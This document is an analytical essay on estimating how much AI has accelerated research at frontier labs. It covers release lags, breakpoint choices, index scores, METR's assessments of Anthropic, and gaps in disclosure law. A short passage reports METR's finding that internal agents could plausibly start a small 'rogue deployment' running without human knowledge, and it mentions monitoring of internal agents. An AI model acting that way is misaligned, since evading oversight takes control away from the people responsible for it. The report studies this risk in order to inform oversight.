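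The extra computing power would also weaken Cotra's conclusion about researchers. Increasing labour and experiments by the same factor, between two and three, could produce the same initial speed-up as increasing labour alone by a factor of four to nine. The extra computing power would weaken one of Davidson's conclusions too. Davidson argues that a doubling achieved with more labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would quickly stop AI from accelerating research. A doubling that also needed many more experiments would be much weaker evidence against that view.

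Hiring probably contributed too. dprkay found that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. But the earlier rate of progress already included the effect of ordinary hiring, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the workforce began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good.

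These arguments make it doubtful that AI caused the initial acceleration in late 2025. They are less convincing for October 2026, when agents were doing far more of the work and METR had seen evidence that its critics hadn't. It seems more likely than not that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by then, if we include the experiments that AI made worthwhile. The 80% figure is too uncertain for precise calculations.

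### Do unreleased models add more than released ones would?

None of this shows how much Anthropic gained by using its models before the public could. AI could have caused most of the acceleration even if staff had used only public models, since those were also improving quickly. METR's chart records when staff got each model, but not how much research they would have done without it. The October poll covered the best internal model but didn't measure how much more it sped up staff than the best public model would have.

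The rough estimate from the previous section was that early access made Anthropic's overall progress about 15% faster. If AI as a whole multiplied progress by 1.74, public models alone would have given a factor of about 1.5:

1.74 / 1.15 ≈ 1.51

On these figures, Anthropic would have kept most of the benefit of AI even without early access. But the calculation combines two weak estimates, and a direct comparison would be much better.

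A company could adapt the design of METR's 2025 trial to compare its best internal model with the best public one. Researchers would list their tasks in advance, and each task would be randomly assigned to one of the two models. Both models would have the same tools, permissions and token budget, so that looser restrictions on the internal model didn't distort the comparison. People who didn't know which model had been used would judge the results. Fewer researchers would refuse to take part than in METR's later work, because they could use AI on every task.

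The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect. For a conventional test with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / (ln r)²

tasks, where r is how many times as fast the internal model makes the work and σ is the spread of the logarithms of task times. With an invented but plausible spread of 1, about 85 tasks per group would be enough to detect the 54% gain in productivity estimated earlier. Detecting a 15% gain would take about 800.

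Faster tasks still don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a model may help most by suggesting better experiments. To measure the effect on progress, a company could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams first and to the rest a few weeks later, then compare how much each group reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Teams share code and ideas, which would make the measured difference too small, and a few weeks might be too short for the best ideas to show results. The company would only have to delay access briefly for half its researchers.

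OpenAI unintentionally came close to making such a comparison when it restricted Astra in August. However, the restriction applied to all its researchers at once, and OpenAI published what happened to its computing power but not to its research results.

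## How far do public releases mislead an outside estimate?

Outsiders can see from public models that Anthropic has sped up, but they notice it late and find it hard to tell whether the higher speed has lasted. Using release dates typically distorts the measured speed by 10 to 20%. The choice of when the faster period starts causes much larger errors, especially when one outstanding model dominates the data.

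### One jump or a lasting acceleration?

Anthropic's unreleased models kept moving further above the old trend, so its progress did not just jump once at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continue at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that it did. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in Anthropic's report on a Haiku model, to METR's 1.9, though some of that increase may come from having several more months of data.

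To an outsider, the scores Anthropic published in the first half of 2026 would have looked like a single jump followed by almost no change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June. Because the scores come from different fits of the index, small differences between them mean little.

Only later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of a lasting acceleration. Its successors should gain about 15.5 points a year from their higher starting point if it was a one-off, and about 29.5 if the acceleration lasts. These predictions diverge by about 1.2 points a month, so they differ by 7 points six months after the jump. An outsider who gets each model two months late has seen only four months of progress by then, over which the predictions differ by 4.7 points. Anthropic's 95% interval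 for a single model extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. The extra two months of data therefore help a lot soon after a jump, but much less a year or two later.

An outside estimate also depends on which model family it uses. dprkay redrew METR's chart without the Mythos models and got a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These trends can't both continue for long, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay suspects that Opus was catching up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. But dprkay seems to have counted Model 3, which was probably a version of Mythos 5.2, as an Opus model, so the true Opus trend may be less steep.

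Outsiders can see Anthropic's speedup without data on its internal models, because it shows on the ordinary ECI, as nostalgebraist noted. It is much harder to see in the scores of the best public model from any company over time. Epoch AI found that this frontier has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. nostalgebraist's explanation for the straight line is that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and dominated the frontier for a while, then Anthropic sped up and caught up with it. One company can therefore double its pace without changing the industry trend much.

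This may be why, as Todd reports, Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's own index but on the post-2024 trend of the public ECI. The ECI figures were unofficial outside estimates, since Epoch AI hadn't yet published a score.

### A growing lag hides progress

The effect of release dates is easy to derive. Let C(t) be the capability of the best internal model at time t, and L(t) the lag before the public gets a model that good. Public capability P is then the internal capability of an earlier date:

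P(t) = C(t − L(t))

Differentiating gives the slope that an outsider measures:

dP/dt = C′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt)

The first factor is the internal slope at the earlier date, and the second depends only on dL/dt, the rate at which the lag is changing. If the lag grows by one month every six months, dL/dt is 1/6, and the public slope is 17% lower than the internal slope was at that earlier date. This formula is the continuous version of the relation between release dates and internal dates given earlier.

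The table applies the formula to a developer whose internal models improve by 29.5 points a year, up from 15.5 in an earlier period when the lag was constant. The true acceleration is therefore a factor of 1.9 in every case.

| Change in the lag over the year | Public slope, points a year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months shorter | 34.4 | 2.2 |
| No change | 29.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 month longer | 27.0 | 1.7 |
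| 2 months longer | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 months longer | 19.7 | 1.3 |

If a company stops releasing models altogether, the lag grows by a month every month, and the public slope is zero however fast the company is progressing.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 show the effect in real data. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and a release date of 17 December 2024, and o3 a score of 147.1 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The releases were 120 days apart, so the score rose at a rate of 13.4 points a year. But OpenAI had announced the models on 12 September and 20 December 2024, only 99 days apart, which gives a rate of 16.2 points a year. Using release dates lowers the estimate by about 17% because the wait between announcement and release was three weeks longer for o3 than for o1. The comparison is rough because the versions OpenAI first showed may have differed from the ones it released, and its staff presumably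 had both models before the announcements.

The distortion can be much larger between two neighbouring releases. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 reached METR 36 days apart but the public 69 days apart, so the slope based on public release dates may have been only about half the internal one. Such swings partly cancel over a year or more, which is a good reason not to estimate the pace from the latest two models.

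A constant lag doesn't change the slope, but it can still bias an estimate of acceleration. Suppose a company speeds up from 15.5 to 29.5 points a year in October 2025, and the public gets each model two months later. The public trend then steepens in December. An outsider who knows about October and measures public progress over the following 12 months includes two months at the old rate:

(2 × 15.5 + 10 × 29.5) / 12 ≈ 27.2 points a year

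An outsider would estimate an acceleration of 1.75 instead of 1.9. This error shrinks as the fast period gets longer, and the outsider can avoid it by moving the starting date two months later.

### Mixed dates exaggerate progress

An outsider can make the opposite error by using release dates for old models and internal dates for new ones. This is tempting because most of the available internal dates are for recent models.

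Suppose staff got two models 12 months apart and the release lag was two months. If the first model is plotted at its release and the second at the date staff got it, they appear only 10 months apart. The same gain in capability then looks 12/10 = 1.2 times as fast. For a true span T and a lag L, the slope is too steep by a factor of

T / (T − L)

The error shrinks as the period gets longer. A two-month lag inflates the slope by 50% over six months, but by 9% over two years. Fitting a line to more models doesn't necessarily help. An ordinary least-squares fit to five evenly spaced models over the same 12 months exaggerates the slope by 22% if only the first two are dated by their release.

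Plotting OpenAI's o1 at its release date and o3 at its announcement date puts them three days apart, which implies an absurd rate of progress of more than 500 points a year.

METR worked from the dates when Anthropic's staff got each model, so its trend should be free of this error if it used such dates throughout. Outsiders can't easily check this for the older models, because Anthropic hasn't published when staff got most of them. But they can work out how much it could matter. If the model at the start of METR's faster period had been plotted at its release by mistake, the real period would be longer than the 12 months on the chart. A two-month lag would lower the acceleration from 1.9 to

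1.9 × 12/14 ≈ 1.6

and a two-week lag would lower it to about 1.8. For the acceleration to disappear altogether, staff would have had to have that first model for nearly 11 months before its release. Mixed dates therefore can't explain away METR's result, although they could take a noticeable amount off it.

### How one model produced an acceleration of 4.28 times

The choice of breakpoint, the date at which the trend may change slope, can matter far more than the lag. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it fitted its AECI scores twice, with the breakpoint at a different model each time.

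| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope, because that slope rests on many models. The later slope more than doubles, from 28.8 to 67.4 points a year, because nearly the same gain is now spread over less than half the time. The later line rises 10.6 points over the about four and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and 11.3 points over the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

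Errors in the scores also distort the slope more over short periods. If Mythos Preview's score were 4 points too high, the slope would be too high by about 24 points a year over two months, 11 over four and a half months and 4 over a year. Scores read off Anthropic's chart, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview, imply a slope of 48 points a year, while Anthropic's fit gives 67.4.

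The date given to Mythos Preview matters just as much. The next table uses those approximate scores and keeps the date for Opus 4.6 fixed at its release on 5 February.

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Slope, points a year | Compared with 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, when staff got an early version | 19 | 154 | 9.8 times |
| 7 April, when Anthropic announced it | 61 | 48 | 3.0 times |
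| 9 June, when the public got a comparable model | 124 | 24 | 1.5 times |

Depending on the dates used, the same 8-point gain can look like an acceleration of anything from 1.5 to nearly 10 times. The highest figure is wrong because it compares the date staff got the newer model with the public release date of Opus 4.6, which staff also had before its release. The other two figures use the April date, when outsiders learned that such a model existed, and the June date, when most of them could use one.

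Of the estimates Anthropic made in April, 1.86 has held up much better, since it is close to the 1.9 that METR found with six more months of data. This was partly luck, because an outsider at the time had no strong reason to prefer Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, and the estimate still depended heavily on Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was close to the old trend but did not affect these calculations, because they count only models that set a new record.

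It is hard to date an acceleration precisely, even with years of data. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's progress on the ECI last accelerated in April 2024, becoming 90% faster. On METR's time horizon, Epoch found that progress became 40% faster in October 2024. Both are plausible measures of the same change, which is associated with reasoning models, but the two dates are six months apart. The two-month uncertainty in the release lag is small by comparison.

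### What tests of public models can add

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, reports METR's own tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. It is a valuable check on a trend for which the evidence otherwise comes mostly from Anthropic's benchmarks. The tests showed rapid improvement, so the faster progress isn't limited to one company's index. But they cover only released models, so they lag behind developers' internal progress as much as any other public measure does, and the abilities they cover are getting harder to measure.

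The formula behind the ECI shows how quickly precision disappears as models approach a perfect score. On a benchmark with N independent questions and slope a, a model that answers a fraction p correctly has a capability estimate with a standard error of about

1 / (a × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

With 100 questions and a slope of 0.1, the error is 2 points when the model gets 50% of the questions right, 4.6 points at 95%, and 7.1 points at 98%. At 29.5 points a year, 7.1 points is nearly three months of progress, which is longer than the average lead that Anthropic's staff had over the public. Combining many benchmarks reduces the error only if some of them are still difficult.

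*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to calculate the AECI for Claude Opus 4.8, instead of the earlier 25, and that the scores of all the models on its chart shifted slightly. Someone who compares an old model's score from one chart with a new model's score from another may therefore mistake a shift in the index for progress. Anthropic also published its AECI results as a chart without a table of values, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to extract the scores from the image before comparing them with METR's time horizons.

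Most tests also cap the computing power an AI agent can use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the cap changes both the measured ability of the models and how fast the frontier appears to advance. The institute's earlier work on hacking tasks suggested that modest limits made models look weaker than they were. If newer models make better use of long runs, a fixed cap will hide some of the recent improvement. Developers can use much more computing power than most testers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as members of the public do.

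These problems mostly lead outsiders to underestimate progress, but the choice of benchmark tasks may lead them to overestimate it. Benchmarks need answers that a grader can check, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Its evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has an obvious source of reward.

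Naam (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the predicted task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best public model on 1 September, the ECI predicted tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

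The second comparison looks four times as bad largely because it compares the whole industry's best model with OpenAI's own data. The ratio of 33 is fairer, and still very large. Part of it may come from tasks that no model could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of real tasks are impossible because of missing information or broken software, no model can reach 80%.

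A large gap between benchmark and real-world performance doesn't by itself refute an acceleration, because the trends would have the same shape if real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmarks suggest. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. This suggests that some of the fast progress on benchmarks hasn't carried over to everyday work. The data cover only four months and don't include Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

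### Computing power

Estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, don't require testing the model, but they are a less reliable guide to capability than they used to be. When the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced better models. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which can improve a model greatly while adding compute that the usual estimates leave out.

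Anthropic's Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These errors matter because outsiders often estimate the efficiency of training methods by taking the total improvement, subtracting the part that larger training runs explain, and attributing the rest to better methods.

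Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models improve as much in a year as they would from a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods. An outsider who thinks the company used five times as much compute will conclude that its methods became twice as efficient. If it actually used only 2.5 times as much, its methods became four times as efficient, and the outsider has credited compute with some of the improvement that came from better methods.

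The size of this error depends on whether the estimates are off by a constant factor. If they are always three times too high, that factor cancels out when one year is compared with the next. If the overestimate has grown over time, outsiders will have underestimated how fast methods are improving. Kaplan's statement is consistent with either case. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration because it had the company's figures. No outside estimate is accurate enough for that.

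The price of renting chips is a more indirect signal, but it responds to developers' internal demand immediately, even before a model is released. Todd suggests that compute prices may be rising, as one would expect if better algorithms were making each chip more useful faster than manufacturers could supply more. Prices also respond to customer demand, factory delays and investors' expectations, so they can support another measurement but can't give a growth rate.

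### Loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic have published pretraining loss curves that include unreleased models. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text. A developer knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before staff can do much with the model and long before customers get it. A loss curve can therefore show progress that isn't yet visible in any public model, without showing what the unreleased model can do.

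But loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models had similar loss and very different scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Release | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the second version of 3.5) | October 2024 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 140 |

The last of these came eight months after the first and scored 10 points higher. That is about 15 points a year, almost exactly the company's long-run trend at the time. Anyone following only the loss would have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress.

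This seriously limits the study of an acceleration that may have begun with reinforcement learning. A flat loss curve can accompany fast progress, as it did for the Sonnet models. A steeper curve is more informative because it suggests larger training runs, better data or better pretraining methods, but it doesn't indicate how much of the gain is due to AI. Curves from different companies also can't be compared directly, because average loss depends on which text the model is predicting and how the company divides that text into pieces. The slope of one company's curve, measured on the same text throughout, is much safer evidence than the difference between two companies' curves.

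### Making an outside estimate

An outside estimate still has some value despite these problems, but it should include enough detail for others to see where it could be wrong. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Take all the scores from a single version of one index, and say which models are included.
2. Choose one dating rule and apply it to every model. This will usually be the public release date, because it is the only date available for all of them.
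3. Choose the breakpoint for a reason other than the scores, such as a known change in training. Then repeat the calculation with the breakpoint one model earlier and one model later, and with each recent model left out in turn.
4. Assume a range for how much the release lag changed over the period. Divide the measured slope by 1 minus that change, expressed as a fraction of the period.
5. Report the result as a range, together with the dating rule and the assumed lag.

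As an example, suppose a developer's public models gained 25 points in the last 12 months, after gaining 15.5 a year before that. The apparent acceleration is 1.6. The outsider doesn't know the lag but thinks it changed by somewhere between one month shorter and two months longer. The internal slope was then between

25 / (1 + 1/12) ≈ 23 and 25 / (1 − 2/12) = 30 points a year

and the acceleration was between 1.5 and 1.9.

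Errors in the scores widen the range. If the first and last scores are each uncertain by 4 points, and the errors are independent, the gain is uncertain by about √2 × 4 ≈ 5.7 points. Combining the worst cases for the scores and the lag gives an acceleration between 1.1 and 2.4. This range is cautious, because the two are unlikely to be at extremes that push the estimate the same way. Fitting the trend to more models would narrow the range, but it still omits uncertainty about the earlier slope and the breakpoint.

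The outsider could report, "Based on public release dates, and assuming the lag changed by between −1 and +2 months over the year, progress was about 1.6 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.4." If the developer then disclosed exactly when its staff got each model, and the lag had not changed, the range would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.0.

An estimate of how good the best internal model is today depends on the length of the lag, not on how the lag has changed. At 25 points a year, a two-week lag would put the internal model about 1 point ahead of the best public one, and a 15-week lag about 7 points ahead. Knowing the internal dates would improve this estimate much more than it would improve an estimate of the rate of progress.

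## What do disclosures, independent assessments and laws reveal?

To follow progress inside an AI company, outsiders need to know whether a new model exists, when staff began using it, how capable it is and how much it speeds up research. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic partly answers each question, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence on the research speedup. Companies' own reports reveal less and usually arrive later. Laws in California, New York and the EU give regulators some information about internal models, but none requires a company to tell the public when its staff start using one.

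### What companies choose to publish

System cards contain the most detail about what a model can do, but companies normally publish them on the day of release, so outsiders can't use them to learn that a new model is coming. Most companies also leave out the date when staff got access to the model, though Anthropic gave it for Claude Mythos Preview.

Statements about the speed of research are often hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and added that it took the figure seriously and that it was consistent with "our own internal experience of the model". Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked to what extent this meant that fourfold was Anthropic's own estimate, and what it was an estimate of.

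Anthropic's risk reports are more useful for tracking internal models because they cover a period instead of a single release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, and disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. If METR's later chart uses the same numbering, Model 2 scored less than two points above a public model, so its ability wasn't much of a surprise.

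Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

A company can only disclose what it knows. In the same report, Anthropic revealed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months before it noticed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. He assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

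The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, asked developers about internal deployment in its 2025 survey. OpenAI answered that outside testers finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. It also cited its safety policy, which requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches "critical" capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI said it had no such model at the time. It applied the policy in August 2026, when it placed restrictions on Astra.

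Other developers' answers ranged from no formal requirements for internal deployment to requiring the same effort as for an external release. One said it logged everything staff did with its models and kept the records for at least 30 days. Such logs would record when staff began using a model and how heavily. But the survey was about safeguards, so the answers don't include dates or estimates of how much the models help with research.

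### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

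The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, but it would have been equally true if the estimate had been 1.2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any published estimate of the acceleration. Two is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so readers could easily have concluded that the company was still well short of it.

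The public statement and the policy may also use different comparisons. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the statement compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI. The policy compares the present rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Faster hiring, for example, would raise the policy's ratio without changing the statement's. A company that publishes an acceleration factor should therefore say what it is comparing.

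Outsiders learned about the private wording on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage period ended. At 29.5 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 9 points in that time, which is more than the gap that opened when staff first got Mythos Preview.

By then investors had received a plainer warning in the share-offering filing that Cotra cites. A company selling shares has to tell investors about important risks, so securities law can reveal information about internal progress, though that isn't its purpose. This only works for companies that sell shares to the public, and their filings needn't include dates or measurements for individual models.

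### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR took its first broad look inside several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

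The report was about whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were completing some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement. These findings describe internal models in general terms and don't include a figure for how much the models accelerated each company's research.

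The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they had considerable influence over its contents. They could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved private information for the report, it could also withdraw without public notice. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

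Because METR organised the exercise around companies instead of releases, it could examine a model the public did not yet know about. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview during the assessment period (16 February to 16 March), but METR did not publish its report until 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic had announced the model.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

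For the assessment published in November, METR had much better access to data on the speed of research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could then say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended on it.

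Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made a similar argument in a post that Brinsa cites, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

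METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions matter more, because a second team might read the same evidence differently. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

As part of its assessment, METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment doesn't verify the figures on computing power that Anthropic published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development*, although Anthropic had said that outside evaluators would monitor measures like these.

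METR also had reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Access improved again towards the end of the assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access like that of employees. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that the six team members got company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. However, the November assessment showed that evaluators who are free to publish their conclusions can still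 be unable to publish the evidence for them.

No other company appears to have allowed a comparable study of its acceleration. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and early November 2026, and none of any other company's. One METR staff member and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents, but that work tested security rather than acceleration.

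### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main laws, as of January 2026, treat models that companies use only internally. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of that year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has very similar provisions, but its duties were not due to begin until January 2027. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them.

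| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments | Confidential summary of risk assessments | A general description of the company's safety processes |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
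| How often | Every three months | Every three months | Updates when risks or capabilities change materially |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Reports throughout a model's life |

California and New York also require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight. Developers must review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". But neither law defines "extensively", so the developer has to decide when the duty begins as use of a model spreads, for example from the training team to a few research groups and then to the whole company.

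The quarterly summaries may arrive too late to reveal a new model before its release. If the timing is random, the chance that a quarterly date falls within an internal period of d days, for periods shorter than a quarter, is about

d / 91

Staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and the chance that a summary would fall due in that period is 46%. For a two-month lag, the chance is 67%. Otherwise, the first summary is due after the model is already public. California also lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, so the interval between summaries can be longer. Even a summary due before release describes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, so it may not include the date staff got the model or any estimate of how much faster research has become.

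EU law may cover internal models more broadly, but its scope is less certain. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to develop commercial models shouldn't qualify. They also argue that the Act generally treats a model as if it were on the market when a company builds it into an internal system.

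However, they also say that a company owes the EU a detailed model report, with test results, only when it places a model on the market. Regulators would then get mainly the general safety framework for an internal model. It isn't obvious how both readings can be right, because a model that counts as on the market should presumably need a detailed report. Maheshwari and colleagues take the broader view that the EU code, like the two state laws, requires reports on the risks of internal use. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a company could reasonably claim that it owes the EU little information about an unreleased model.

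The definition of a frontier model could also leave out some important models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan says most of 2026's Claude models fall below that threshold. If he counts operations the same way, California's rules on internal use don't apply to those models, although the law may still cover Anthropic because of larger ones. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

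### Three gaps in the rules

The first gap, which Kwon and Casper call scope ambiguity, is that undefined terms and research exemptions make it unclear which internal uses the law covers. The clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let the government demand code, training data and model weights. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

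The second gap is that regulators assess models at fixed points, while a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report.

The third gap is that regulators know only what companies tell them. Customers, researchers and journalists examine a public model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. A regulator that can demand documents still has to know there is something to ask for. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their models. Both state laws give regulators summaries without the underlying test data, and neither sets up an independent check.

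Employees are one possible source of information. California requires large developers to give staff who handle critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to provide monthly updates on the company's response. Staff could use this channel to report a hidden danger, but they are less likely to report that research sped up after they got a new model, because that isn't misconduct.

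In other industries, regulators see much more before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit trial plans before they begin testing. Like the nuclear inspectors, METR's team at Anthropic is there every day, but it works by agreement and Anthropic can refuse its requests.

### Comparing the channels

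| Channel | Does a new internal model exist? | When did staff begin using it? | How capable is it? | How much does it speed up research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Usually disclosed only at release | Rarely disclosed | Detailed test results | Sometimes staff surveys or internal tests |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Yes, Model 2 | Only the latest possible date | Some information | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
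| Future of Life Institute survey | No | No | No | No |
| METR's work at four companies | Yes, in general terms | Only that it was by early 2026 | General findings about internal agents | No factor for each company |
| METR's November assessment | Yes, by number | Yes, for most staff | AECI scores | An estimate for all AI use, with most key evidence redacted |
| California and New York | Possibly, to regulators | Not specifically required | Only as far as a risk summary covers it | Not specifically required |
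| EU | Possibly, to regulators | Not specifically required | Uncertain for models used only internally | Not specifically required |

The last column is the weakest throughout, and none of the channels separates the effect of unreleased models from that of public ones. The second column would be the easiest to fill, because every company knows when it gave its staff access to a model.

### How much more should companies disclose?

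Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing power. Its concern about speeding up other developers is partly about safety, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds everyone up increases the danger. But keeping such methods secret also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for a particular redaction.

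These arguments are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Estimates of algorithmic progress or an analysis of bottlenecks could show a competitor where to put its researchers. The date when staff got access to a model and the model's score on a broad index reveal very little about how the company built it. Anthropic let METR publish both for several unreleased models, so it apparently considered the risk acceptable. Publishing them promptly would have some drawbacks, since rivals might hurry to catch up and thieves would know there was something new to steal. A delay of a few weeks would reduce those drawbacks and still give outsiders the information sooner than they often get it now.

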